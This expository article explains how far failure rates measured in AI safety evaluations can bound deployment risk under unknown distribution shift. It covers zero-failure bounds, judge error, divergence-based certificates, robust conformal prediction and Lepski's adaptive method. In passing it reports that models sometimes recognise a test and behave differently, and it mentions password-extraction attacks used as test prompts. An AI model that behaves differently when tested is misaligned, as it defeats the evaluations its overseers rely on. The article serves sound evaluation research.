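# Bounding deployment risk from safety evaluations when the distribution shift is unknown

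## What does a safety evaluation certify?

A safety evaluation measures how often an AI system produces harmful or otherwise unacceptable output. An evaluator gives the system a set of inputs, a human or automated judge marks each output as acceptable or as a failure, and the evaluator reports the failure rate. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and they, their customers and regulators treat the results as evidence about what will happen after release. Elementary statistics covers the first step of that inference well, from the test prompts to the wider population of prompts they represent, but it does not cover the second step, from that population to whatever users type.

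Take a language model that gives no harmful answer on 3,000 test prompts.

### The zero-failure bound

A clean sheet does not mean a failure rate of zero. Suppose the model's true failure rate on prompts of this kind is p. Each prompt passes with probability 1 − p, and if the prompts are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. At a true rate of 0.2%, a clean sheet on 3,000 prompts has a probability of about 0.25%, so a model that bad would almost never produce one. At 0.05% the probability is 22%, and a clean sheet is nothing unusual. The upper bound lies at the rate where a clean sheet becomes implausible, which by convention means a probability of 5%:

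(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.000998

That is about 0.1%, or one prompt in a thousand, at 95% confidence. The 95% means that an evaluator who always computes the bound this way will publish a figure below the true rate in at most 5% of evaluations.

The formula comes from medicine. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive it for small trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect, and they warn against concluding that the treatment is harmless. In their example, seven patients without hearing loss support only the claim that the true rate is below 31%, at 90% confidence. At 95% confidence, the bound is approximately 3/n, known as the "rule of three". Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the exact version to AI benchmarks. Zero failures on the 520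 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used adversarial set, give a bound of 0.57%, and zero on 2,100 prompts give 0.14%. A bound of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 prompts with no failures, and one in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

All of these figures assume independent prompts, but benchmark developers seldom write 3,000 unrelated ones. They write templates and paraphrase them, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within it. Kaur calculates that families of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4. The 3,000 prompts are then equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 0.34%. This is an approximation, and Kaur recommends modelling the dependence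 directly. It also matters whether prompts or responses are counted. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had drawn a harmful response from its model Claude 2, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not publish the number of harmful responses, which is closer to what users would experience.

The bound also assumes a reliable judge. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, write the rate that an imperfect judge reports as

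reported rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags by mistake. A judge that raises no false alarms but misses half of the failures halves the reported rate, so the clean sheet on 3,000 prompts supports a bound of 0.2% and not 0.1%.

Real judges can disagree by much more than a factor of two. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) ran 13 open models on five safety benchmarks and used all five benchmarks' scorers to grade the responses to each benchmark's prompts. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, the native scorer labeled 97% of responses unsafe, while the other four labeled between 12% and 45% of the same responses unsafe. Part of this gap comes from different definitions of "unsafe".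 The native scorer counts almost any answer to a forbidden question, while the strictest of the others requires specific harmful details. A bound on "the failure rate" is therefore a bound on the rate of whatever the judge counts as a failure. In at least some fields, using expert judges does not resolve the problem. One developer of a mental-health benchmark told Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, that even clinical psychiatrists struggle to identify harm.

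Finally, the evaluator must have drawn the prompts at random from some population, because the bound applies only to that population. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sample many responses to a single fixed prompt and use a two-sided version of the same bound to limit the probability that the prompt yields harm. Three thousand clean responses to one prompt would give a bound of 0.12%, nearly the same as before, but it would apply only to that prompt.

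### Risk in the test and risk in use

The evaluator samples inputs and outcomes from the evaluation distribution, P. The deployment distribution, Q, is the distribution of inputs and outcomes when the system is in use. Risk is the expected loss under a distribution. Here the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so risk is the probability that an output is a failure. R_P denotes the risk under P, and R_Q denotes the risk under Q.

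A safety certificate is an upper bound U on R_Q that an evaluator computes from data and that R_Q exceeds with at most a stated probability α, such as 5%. The coverage of a bound or interval is the probability that it contains the true value. A certificate is honest over a class of possible distributions if its coverage is high enough for every member of the class:

Pr(R_Q ≤ U) ≥ 1 − α for every pair (P, Q) in the class

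The words "for every" are important. Robins and van der Vaart (2006), in *Adaptive nonparametric confidence sets*, require honesty over every parameter value that the statistician considers possible, and write that dropping this requirement "appears to contradict the very definition of a confidence set".

All assumptions about deployment enter through the choice of class. The 0.1% figure is a valid certificate if the class contains only pairs with Q equal to P, but it is worthless if the class contains all pairs. Suppose the model fails on every request in Welsh and on no others, and none of the 3,000 test prompts is in Welsh. The deployment risk is then the share q of real requests that are in Welsh, but the test results are the same whether q is zero, 1% or 100%. Kaur gives a general version of this argument, in which all failures fall in a region of inputs that is vanishingly rare under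 the test distribution and almost certain under the deployment distribution. Without some assumption that links the two distributions, a test with no failures puts no upper bound on deployment risk.

### Estimates and guarantees

An estimate of risk is a single figure meant to be close to the truth, and it is judged by its typical error. A guarantee is a bound, judged first by how often it is wrong in the worst case the class allows, and then by how tight it is. On the 3,000 prompts, the natural estimate of R_P is zero and the guarantee is 0.1%. If the true rate is 0.03%, the estimate is off by only 0.03 percentage points, which is excellent, but it would be useless as an upper bound because it is below the true rate.

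Feng and colleagues build this asymmetry into their definition of certification. They presume that the model's failure rate is at or above a tolerated threshold, and certify the model only if they can reject that presumption using the data. This limits the chance of certifying an unsafe model, but it also means they sometimes fail to certify a safe one.

The gap between predicting risk and bounding it widens at deployment, because nobody has observed Q. A developer who predicts that R_Q will be about equal to R_P will be right whenever use resembles the test closely enough, and could be right for years. To publish an upper bound, the developer also needs grounds for saying how wrong that prediction could be. Robins and van der Vaart credit the statistician Birgé with the general observation that some estimators are close to the truth even though nobody can tell from the data how close.

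### Two ways for use to differ from the test

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sorts distribution shifts by which part of the distribution changes, and two of its categories matter most here. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, while the outcome distribution for each input stays the same. In a conditional shift, the outcome distribution for a given input changes.

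Covariate shift occurs, for example, when a chatbot's users ask many medical questions but its test set contained few. The model still answers any given question just as well as it did in the test.

| Type of question | Share under P | Share under Q | Density ratio | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 2% | 20% | 10 | 0.5% |
| Other | 98% | 80% | 0.82 | 0.05% |

The average failure rate is R_P = 0.059% when weighted by the test shares and R_Q = 0.14% when weighted by the deployment shares. The second rate is more than twice the first, although the model has not changed.

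The density ratio in the fourth column, w(x) = q(x)/p(x), is how many times more likely an input x is under Q than under P, where p(x) and q(x) are its probabilities, or densities, under the two distributions. Under covariate shift, weighting each test input by this ratio corrects the estimate. An evaluator who counts each medical test question ten times and every other question 0.82 times recovers 0.14% from the test data alone. This method needs the right ratios, and it fails for inputs that P never produces, such as the Welsh requests, because the test data contain no examples of them to weight.

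Total variation distance condenses the whole shift into one number. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

(Strictly, the maximum is a supremum.) The distance runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. In the table, the event with the largest difference is "the question is medical", so the distance is 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18.

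In a conditional shift, the questions stay the same but how likely the model is to fail on them changes. The survey's example is "Which team does Messi play for?" A model trained before 2023 may well answer Paris Saint-Germain, which was correct until Messi moved to Inter Miami. The developer can also cause the shift. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) considers tasks that stay the same while the settings for running the model change after calibration, so a guarantee for the old settings need not hold for the new ones. In a small illustration, Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's responses to one prompt at two values of temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. They saw no harmful responses at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

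Density ratios over inputs can't detect a change in failure rates on the same questions. If the distribution of questions stays the same, every ratio equals 1, and reweighting leaves the estimated failure rate unchanged. The total variation distance between the two input distributions is also zero. Only the distance between the joint distributions of inputs and outcomes reflects the change. If the failure rate on every question rises from 0.1% to 1%, that distance is 0.009.

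Recalibrating with new labels can restore precision after a shift, but it can also make a system answer fewer queries. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested systems that may decline to answer when they are unsure. After a conditional shift of 5% on the paper's severity scale, recalibration brought the precision of the answers back to 0.913, but the system answered only about half as many queries as before. After a 10% shift, the recalibrated system declined to answer any queries.

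### Working without the unknown quantity

The shift magnitude measures how far Q is from P on a specified scale, such as total variation distance. Developers usually do not know it before release. Statisticians have terms for procedures that must work without knowing this number, which can be explained using the example of a skiing holiday.

A skier can rent skis for $10 a day or buy a pair for $100, and does not know how long the snow will last. If it can last at most four days, renting is best and costs at most $40. If it might last a hundred days, buying on the first morning keeps the cost to $100. These two figures are minimax risks, the smallest worst-case cost that any plan can achieve for each class of possible seasons. In statistics, the size of an error takes the place of the cost.

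An oracle is an idealised skier who knows the limit on the season's length. An adaptive procedure is a plan for a skier who does not know the limit and tries to match the oracle anyway. A good one is to rent for nine days and buy on the tenth morning. In a short season this skier pays what the oracle pays, and in a long one $190 against the oracle's $100. No other fixed buying day has a better worst-case ratio, so the cost of adaptation is a factor of 1.9. (Picking the day at random improves it a little.)

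Now suppose that on the first morning the skier must promise a parent a limit on the total bill. An oracle who knows that the snow will melt overnight can promise $10. The ordinary skier has to promise at least $100, or $190 under the plan of renting first, even if the snow does melt overnight. The amount spent can depend on how long the season turns out to be, but the promise has to hold for every length the season might have.

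Cai (2012), in *Minimax and Adaptive Inference in Nonparametric Function Estimation*, reviews a mathematical counterpart, the problem of recovering a curve from noisy data when the curve's smoothness is unknown. Estimates of the whole curve can often adapt to the unknown smoothness with no loss of accuracy. For estimates of the curve's height at one point, adapting typically increases the error by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the sample size. For confidence intervals around that height, Cai reports that adaptation is essentially impossible in many common cases.

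AI evaluators already face a mild form of this problem when they use automated judges. Feng and colleagues compared practical certification methods with an oracle that is given the judge's exact error rates. With 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, every practical method performed worse than the oracle.

### Why evaluation prompts differ from use

Much of the difference between P and Q is deliberate. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the usual pre-release test prompts as a mix of synthetic, handwritten, and real-traffic examples, the last picked because they were difficult, severe or adversarial. Evaluators seek out hard cases because a failure that occurs once in a million conversations would take millions of ordinary prompts to find, while a skilled tester can look for it directly.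 But the failure rate on such prompts can't be taken as the failure rate in use. Williams and colleagues add that test suites can be too narrow to cover what people do with a new model, and that models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently.

*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found the same gap between testing and use across the field. It found that 81% test only for known, predefined risks, 89% use fixed data, and 68% consist of single exchanges, although real conversations often last longer. Most benchmarks (79%) reduce safety to a pass rate, and Yu and colleagues object that benchmark developers often present this frequency as if it were the probability of unsafe behaviour. Developers discuss how a score relates to deployment risk only in disclaimers. Practitioners seem to recognise this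 problem. The industry participants in Li and colleagues' interviews did not use published benchmarks for their own safety decisions and relied on adversarial testing, user logs and user feedback, though the whole study had only five participants.

As a remedy, Yu and colleagues propose that evaluators treat the benchmark failure rate, R_P, as a lower limit on deployment risk, R_Q, and add a safety margin, as engineers do. The lower limit is doubtful for adversarial benchmarks, where hard prompts can push R_P well above R_Q. Yu and colleagues would base the size of the margin on conservative bounds or on experts' judgement of how much failures might multiply in use. Whoever sets the margin is in effect choosing a shift cap, an upper limit on the shift magnitude that someone assumes or enforces before seeing the data.

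## How much does a certificate weaken when the size of the shift is known?

If a developer knows the size of the shift between evaluation and deployment but not its direction, the developer can calculate the highest deployment risk consistent with that size and publish it as a certificate. A developer who doesn't know the size cannot expect to do better, so these bounds are the benchmark for adaptive procedures.

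The running example in this section is the test of 3,000 clean prompts, and r is the evaluation risk, R_P. The test shows with 95% confidence that r is at most 0.1%. When failures are rare, all the bounds below increase with r, so substituting 0.1% for r gives a bound on deployment risk with the same confidence.

### Total variation, density ratios and chi-square

Total variation distance is a maximum over all events, and failure is one of them, so the two failure rates cannot differ by more than that distance:

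R_Q ≤ r + TV(P, Q)

If the distance between evaluation and deployment is 0.02, a certified bound of 0.1% on the risk of failure rises to 2.1%. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), a paper on people who adapt their behaviour to a classifier, proves the same inequality for any loss between 0 and 1. No smaller bound holds in every case, because if deployment turns 2% of all outputs from acceptable ones into failures and changes nothing else, the distance is exactly 0.02 and the risk rises from 0.1% to 2.1%.

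The distance here is between joint distributions of inputs and outcomes. Under covariate shift, the distance between the input distributions is enough, because running the same model and judge on both cannot increase that distance. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) uses this fact for language models that decline to answer when they are unsure. But an evaluator can also change the outcome distribution while keeping the prompts fixed. Some audits score prewritten answers instead of the model's own, and *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) shows that the measured risk can then be wrong by as much as the total variation distance between the two sources of answers.

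A cap on the density ratio gives a multiplicative bound. If no combination of input and outcome is more than B times as likely under Q as under P, then failures as a group cannot be more than B times as likely either:

R_Q ≤ B · r

With B = 20, the certificate is 2%.

The chi-square divergence measures how far the density ratio w typically strays from 1. It is the average, under P, of (w − 1)². To get a bound from it, let F be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Since w − 1 averages to zero under P, the increase in risk is

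R_Q − r = average under P of (w − 1)(F − r)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the product of the two root-mean-square sizes. Those sizes are √χ² for w − 1 and √(r(1 − r)) for F − r, so

R_Q ≤ r + √(χ² · r(1 − r))

With χ² = 1, the second term is 3.2% and the certificate is about 3.3%.

Very different shifts can have a chi-square divergence (χ²) of 1. If half of the test traffic disappears in deployment and the other half doubles, χ² is 1, and the failure rate can at most double, to 0.2%. If failures become 33 times as common and everything else stays almost the same, χ² is also 1. The oracle gives only the value of χ², so the certificate has to cover both shifts.

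For the same reason, these bounds can be far above the actual risk. The medical chatbot had a failure rate of 0.059% in the test and 0.14% in use. The shift between them has a total variation distance of 0.18, a largest density ratio of 10 and a chi-square divergence of 1.65. Knowing each of these gives certificates of 18%, 0.59% and 3.2%, respectively. All three are valid, but the one from total variation is about 130 times the actual failure rate in use.

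Total variation does have the advantage of coping with inputs that the test never produced. If 1% of requests are in Welsh and the test contained none, the density ratio for those requests is infinite, and so is χ², while the total variation distance is only 0.01. The Hellinger distance H, defined by H² = 1 − Σ√(p·q), also stays finite. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, derive a bound from it that needs only the mean and variance of the loss, and no access to the inside of the model. For a loss that is either 0 or 1, it works out as

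R_Q ≤ r + (1 − 2r)s² + 2s√(1 − s²) · √(r(1 − r)), where s² = H²(2 − H²)

If 2% of traffic consists of entirely new inputs, H is about 0.1 and the certificate is 3.0%, while the highest risk such traffic could produce is 2.1%. Weber and colleagues computed certificates of this kind for image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, where earlier methods had given no usable figure.

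### Why rare failures are so sensitive

A shift of 0.02 raises the certificate by 2 percentage points. That is a small change for a model that fails 10% of the time, whose certificate rises to 12%, but for a model that fails 0.1% of the time, the certificate rises to 2.1%, which is 21 times as high.

| Evaluation risk | TV = 0.02 | B = 20 | χ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 100% | 40% |
| 1% | 3% | 20% | 11% |
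| 0.1% | 2.1% | 2% | 3.3% |
| 0.01% | 2.01% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.001% | 2.001% | 0.02% | 0.32% |

How much the certificate improves as the model gets safer depends on the kind of cap. When evaluation risk in the table falls by a factor of 100, from 0.1% to 0.001%, the certificate also falls by a factor of 100 under the density-ratio cap, by about 10 under the chi-square cap, and hardly at all under the total variation cap. Once the total variation distance is much larger than the failure rate, a safer model or a longer test barely lowers the certificate.

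Total variation and chi-square limit an average over everything the system does. Failures make up a tiny part of that average, so they can become many times more common without changing it much. The density-ratio cap applies to every input and outcome separately, including failures. Its drawback, as Ai and Ren (2024) point out in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, is that B must cover the largest ratio anywhere, even if that ratio occurs on very few inputs.

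Certifying a deployment risk of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean test prompts if there is no shift. With B = 20, the evaluation risk has to be below 0.005%, which takes about 60,000. With χ² = 1, it has to be below one in a million, which takes about 3 million. With a total variation distance of 0.02, no number of prompts is enough.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example at the scale of a large chatbot. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request that it should refuse. A test with a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about a hundred. If the evaluation distribution never produces these prompts, a total variation distance of one in a hundred million between evaluation and deployment is enough to account for all of them.

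Other measures of distance do not help. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in both Kullback–Leibler divergence (another average of density ratios) and transport distance (explained below), and still differ by any amount in their riskiest inputs, if deployment is large enough. They also tested a method that forecasts the worst failure in deployment from a small set of test prompts. The prompts were attempts to extract a password from a small language model. When they drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the other families, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

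### Robust conformal prediction

A developer can also use the same arithmetic in reverse, starting from a target, such as 90% of answers being right, and working out how cautious the system has to be to meet it after a shift.

Conformal prediction is the usual way to obtain a certificate when there is no shift. The system outputs a set of candidate answers instead of a single answer. A score measures how badly each candidate fits the input, and the developer computes the scores of the correct answers on a calibration sample. The set for a new input contains every candidate that scores below the 90% quantile of those calibration scores. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the sample, the set contains the correct answer with at least 90% probability.

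This guarantee is fragile. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) calibrated image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then applied them to new test sets that other researchers had built by carefully following the original procedures. Coverage was 88% instead of 95% on the new CIFAR-10 test set, and 80% instead of 90% on the new ImageNet test set.

To fix this, they require coverage for every distribution in a ball around the calibration distribution, with the shift cap as its radius. They measure distance with an f-divergence, the average under P of f(w), where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-square divergence, and f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

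Searching through all the distributions in such a ball sounds hard, but it reduces to a problem with one unknown. Suppose the correct answer scores below some threshold with probability β under P. Grouping all outcomes into "below" and "above" can only shrink an f-divergence, so it is enough to ask how small the probability of "below" can become when there are just two outcomes. For chi-square, the answer is

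β − √(χ² · β(1 − β))

This is the earlier bound on failures, rewritten for successes. The developer sets the expression equal to the target, solves for β, and uses the β quantile of the calibration scores. For a 90% target, this is the 92.6% quantile when χ² = 0.01 and the 99.2% quantile when χ² = 1. In the second case, the candidate sets may become very large.

If the true shift is larger than the cap, coverage declines gradually. A developer who planned for χ² = 0.01 and encountered χ² = 0.04 would have about 87% coverage instead of 90%. In experiments by Cauchois and colleagues, the robust sets covered the correct label more often than the standard ones on all the new image test sets, and were not much larger. The researchers had to choose the radius from the calibration data by a partly heuristic method.

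In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) apply the technique to a vehicle that has to steer around moving obstacles. They add a safety margin to the conformal quantile, and the margin grows with the radius. They acknowledge the same difficulty, that nobody can know the radius without some prior knowledge, so they estimate it. They also try to shrink it by using a generative model to produce synthetic calibration data for the conditions the vehicle currently observes, which brings the calibration distribution closer to the real one. In simulation, the robust version met its 90% target in ten shifted environments, while a version that used one fixed calibration set and planned its whole route in advance often collided.

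The conformal guarantee is also slightly weaker than a safety certificate because it holds on average over calibration samples. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* notes that any one sample can leave the system with a risk above the target. With a safety certificate, this can happen only with a stated probability.

### Treating covariate and conditional shift separately

A developer can often see which inputs users send, even without knowing which outputs fail. A ball around the joint distribution does not use this information. Ai and Ren use it to correct for the covariate shift, by reweighting the calibration data with density ratios, and apply the worst-case ball only to the conditional shift.

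The medical chatbot illustrates the gain. Suppose that, on top of the change in topics, the outcome distribution for each question may shift by a chi-square divergence of up to 0.01. The joint divergence is then at most 1.68, and the joint bound is 3.2%. Reweighting first recovers the failure rate of 0.14%, and the allowance for the conditional shift raises it to

0.14% + √(0.01 × 0.0014 × 0.9986) ≈ 0.51%

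The certificate is about six times tighter. The joint ball includes deployment distributions in which the extra traffic falls mostly on questions the model gets wrong. Looking at the actual questions can rule out most of those distributions.

Ai and Ren found an even larger difference in a simulation with 50 input variables and a coverage target of 90%. Standard conformal prediction and reweighting alone both fell short of the target. The joint ball often produced intervals of infinite length, which are valid but useless. The separate treatment came very close to 90% coverage when given the true size of the conditional shift. They saw a similar pattern when they used data from New York to predict incomes in South Dakota. The separate treatment met its 80% target with much smaller prediction sets than the joint ball produced.

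The method depends on accurate density ratios, and coverage falls as the error in them grows. Estimating the ratios requires unlabelled deployment inputs, which a developer may not have before release. The conditional radius remains an assumption whether or not those inputs are available.

### Transport distance

The measures so far don't account for how similar two inputs are, so a test question with a new typo counts as a new input, just as a request in Welsh does. Transport distance, also known as Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance the test inputs would have to move for their distribution to match that of the deployment inputs, so a typo adds very little, unlike a request in Welsh.

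For this to limit risk, nearby inputs must have similar failure rates. Let L be a Lipschitz constant, meaning a limit on how much the probability of failure can change per unit of distance. Under covariate shift,

R_Q ≤ r + L · W(P, Q)

where W is the transport distance between the input distributions. If inputs move by 0.1 units on average and the failure probability changes by at most 0.2 per unit, the certificate is once again 2.1%.

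Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, want every term in such a bound to be computable. They obtain L by multiplying a limit on how fast the loss changes with the model's output by a limit on how fast the output changes with the input. But their proof compares the outputs for two inputs against the same distribution of correct answers, and in a safety evaluation the acceptable answers can change abruptly with the input. "Up to four grams a day" is an ordinary answer to a question about paracetamol for an adult, but a dangerous one if the question says "toddler" instead. If a model gave that answer to both questions, its output would not change at all, but its failure probability would jump from 0 to 1. L therefore has to limit how fast the failure probability itself changes with the input.

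No useful limit of this kind seems to be available for language models. If distance is the number of words that differ, any model's failure probability can change by at most 1 per word, but with L = 1 the transport bound is never better than the total variation bound. To get a better bound, the developer would have to show that changing one word never changes the failure probability by much, and the paracetamol example suggests that this is false.

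The alternative is to measure distance between the model's internal numerical representations of text. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports how hard it is to keep a standard transformer smooth in this sense. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 10 predicted internet text with 21% accuracy. Matching an ordinary baseline's 39.4% accuracy required a bound of 10^264. The bound is an upper limit on the model's sensitivity, and the true sensitivity may be far lower, but a certificate can use only a proven limit. If the same bound applied to the sensitivity of the failure probability, the inputs could move by no more than about 10^−266 units on average before the certificate exceeded 2.1%.

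Weber and colleagues likewise complain that smoothness bounds for large networks in general either take too much computation or are too loose to be useful. *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention* (2026) bounds how much an attack on a model's internal state can change its behaviour, and takes the existence of a Lipschitz constant as a "mild assumption". That may be reasonable for designing a defence, but computing a certificate also requires the constant's value.

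### The Ben-David bound

The best-known bound of this type comes from domain adaptation, the study of how to train a classifier on one distribution and use it on another. Ben-David and colleagues published it in 2010. For a classifier h from a class H of possible classifiers, where risk is the rate of wrong labels,

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The divergence d measures only the differences between P and Q that matter to classifiers in H. For each pair of these classifiers, the set of inputs on which they disagree has a probability under P and a probability under Q. Half of d is the largest difference between those two probabilities over all pairs. That difference never exceeds the total variation distance between the input distributions and can be much smaller. Developers can also estimate d from unlabeled inputs.

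The last term, λ, arises because the proof compares h with h*, the classifier in H with the lowest combined error under P and Q. λ is that combined error. Under Q, the error rate of h is at most its rate of disagreement with h* plus the error rate of h*. Moving from Q to P changes the rate of disagreement by at most ½d. Under P, the two classifiers can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their error rates. The error rates of h* under P and Q add up to λ, which gives the bound.

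Part of λ is the error rate of h* under Q. Measuring it requires deployment labels, meaning outputs sampled at random from real use and judged as failures or not. Gokavarapu and colleagues call this the classical obstruction in the field, and avoid it only by assuming no conditional shift. When Messi changed clubs, users kept asking the same question, so d did not change, but no fixed answer was right both before and after the move. If every question were like that one, d would be 0 and λ would be 1. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also warns that matching the input distributions perfectly may not be enough.

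*Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) argues that λ, which researchers often treat as negligible, can become substantial when developers train a model to make the two input distributions look alike, the standard way to reduce d. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) explains that λ can be removed from the formula, but the term that replaces it measures how well the correct labelling for one distribution works on the other. Calculating this term also requires knowing the correct labels in deployment.

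When failures are rare, even a small λ makes up most of the bound. With an evaluation risk of 0.1% and no divergence between the inputs, a λ of 2% gives a certificate of 2.1%. To confirm that λ was that low, a developer would have to collect deployment labels. If about 150 of them showed no failures, the zero-failure bound would put R_Q below 2% without the test results or the size of the shift.

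## What does an estimate lose when a quantity it depends on is unknown?

All the certificates above need a limit on the size of the shift, and developers seldom have one. Statisticians worked out how much an estimate loses when such a number is unknown in an older problem, that of estimating the height of a curve at one point from noisy data when the curve's smoothness is unknown. Like the size of the shift, smoothness determines how much the data from elsewhere reveal about the point of interest.

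Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model fails in conversations of exactly 10,000 words, and has n test conversations of different lengths. Hardly any have exactly 10,000 words, so the evaluator averages the outcomes over a window of similar lengths.

### The bias-variance trade-off

A narrow window contains few conversations, so the estimate has high variance. A wide window contains more, but some are much shorter or longer than 10,000 words and may have a different failure rate, which would bias the estimate.

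Let h be the width of the window as a share of the whole range of lengths. The window then contains about nh conversations, and the variance is proportional to 1/(nh). The bias depends on the smoothness, β. For β up to 1, the heights of the curve at two points a distance d apart differ by at most a constant times d^β. With β = 1 the curve has a limited slope, while β = 1/2 also allows sharp spikes. (Values above 1 restrict how fast the slope itself can change.) The bias is then at most a constant times h^β, and leaving out constants,

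mean squared error ≈ h^(2β) + 1/(nh)

The two terms are equal when h = n^(−1/(2β+1)). An oracle who knows β picks this window and achieves an error of order

n^(−2β/(2β+1))

With a million conversations and β = 1, the oracle's window covers 1% of the range and holds about 10,000 conversations, and each term of the mean squared error is 0.0001. With β = 1/2, the window should be a tenth as wide, and each term is 0.001. Using either window for the other curve makes the mean squared error about five times as large as it needs to be.

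### Lepski's logarithm

In 1990 the statistician Lepski proved that no estimator can match the oracle at a single point for every β. The best rate that an adaptive procedure can achieve has n/log n in place of n:

(n/log n)^(−2β/(2β+1))

For β = 1 and n = 1,000,000, the natural logarithm of n is 13.8, and the adaptive evaluator's error is 13.8^(2/3), or about 5.8, times the oracle's. The adaptive evaluator with a million conversations does about as well as an oracle with 72,000. The factor grows slowly, reaching only 7.5 at a billion conversations. Lepski and Spokoiny (1997), in *Optimal Pointwise Adaptive Methods in Nonparametric Estimation*, call this factor "an unavoidable payment for pointwise adaptation".

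Some prior knowledge reduces the loss. Lepski and Spokoiny's version of the logarithm depends on the ratio between the widest and the narrowest window under consideration. If the evaluator in the example could rule out all windows except those between 0.1% and 1% of the range, the logarithm would be log 10 ≈ 2.3 instead of 13.8, and the factor would fall from 5.8 to roughly 1.7. The loss also varies with the true curve's smoothness, β. In *Pointwise Adaptive M-estimation in Nonparametric Regression* (2011), it is typically a power of (b − β) log n, where b is the greatest smoothness that the statistician allows for, so it shrinks as β approaches b.

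Estimates of the whole curve, judged by squared error averaged over all lengths, can often avoid this loss, as Cai's review reported. *Tuning parameter selection in econometrics* (Chetverikov, 2024) describes Mallows's method for doing this. The statistician fits curves of increasing flexibility and computes how far each one lies from the data on average. That figure understates the error of the more flexible curves, which partly follow the noise, so Mallows adds 2σ²k/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise and k is the number of terms in the fitted curve. The result estimates each curve's total error, up to a constant shared by all the curves. Because this estimate averages over n data points, it is accurate enough that, under suitable conditions, the ratio of the chosen curve's error to the best candidate's tends to 1.

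The error at a single point is not averaged over the whole range. Chetverikov notes that cross-validation, the usual way to tune a machine learning model, also works only for the error over the whole range. Deployment risk is a single number, so estimation at a single point is the closer comparison.

Whether the logarithm appears also depends on how the evaluator scores errors. Mean squared error heavily weights rare, large misses. If the evaluator asks only that the error stay within a fixed multiple of the oracle's in, say, 95% of samples, the logarithm can disappear. *Adaptive estimation of linear functionals under different performance measures* (Cai and Low, 2005) reports that one estimator can then match the oracle's rate for both a smooth and a rough class of curves. This result is less reassuring for safety, where the most worrying error is a rare, large underestimate.

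### Lepski's method

Lepski also found a procedure that achieves the adaptive rate. It widens the window until the estimate changes by more than noise can explain.

1. List candidate windows from narrow to wide, each wider than the last by some factor.
2. For each window, compute the average outcome and its standard error.
3. Compare each window's average with those of all the narrower windows. The difference may be at most about √(2 log n) times the narrower window's standard error.
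4. Among the windows that pass every comparison, choose the widest.

Suppose the evaluator tries three windows, with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 conversations, and gets failure rates of 10.4%, 10.1% and 16%. The standard errors are about 0.97, 0.30 and 0.12 percentage points. With n = 1,000,000, the permitted difference between two windows is 5.3 times the narrower window's standard error. The middle window differs from the narrow one by 0.3 points, within the permitted 5.1, so the evaluator accepts it. The wide window differs from the middle one by 5.9 points, more than the permitted 1.6, so the evaluator rejects it and reports 10.1%.

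The ideal window is roughly the widest one whose bias is still smaller than its noise. It will almost certainly pass, because the narrower windows have even less bias and only noise separates them from it, so the method almost never stops too early. If the method goes on to a wider window, that window has passed a comparison with the ideal one, and their averages can differ by no more than the permitted amount. This amount is larger than the noise. If the widest window had given 11.5% instead of 16%, it would have passed, and the evaluator would have reported a figure 1.4 points away from that of the middle window, whose standard error was only 0.3. Balancing the bias against the permitted amount, instead of against the noise alone, gives Lepski's rate with its logarithm.

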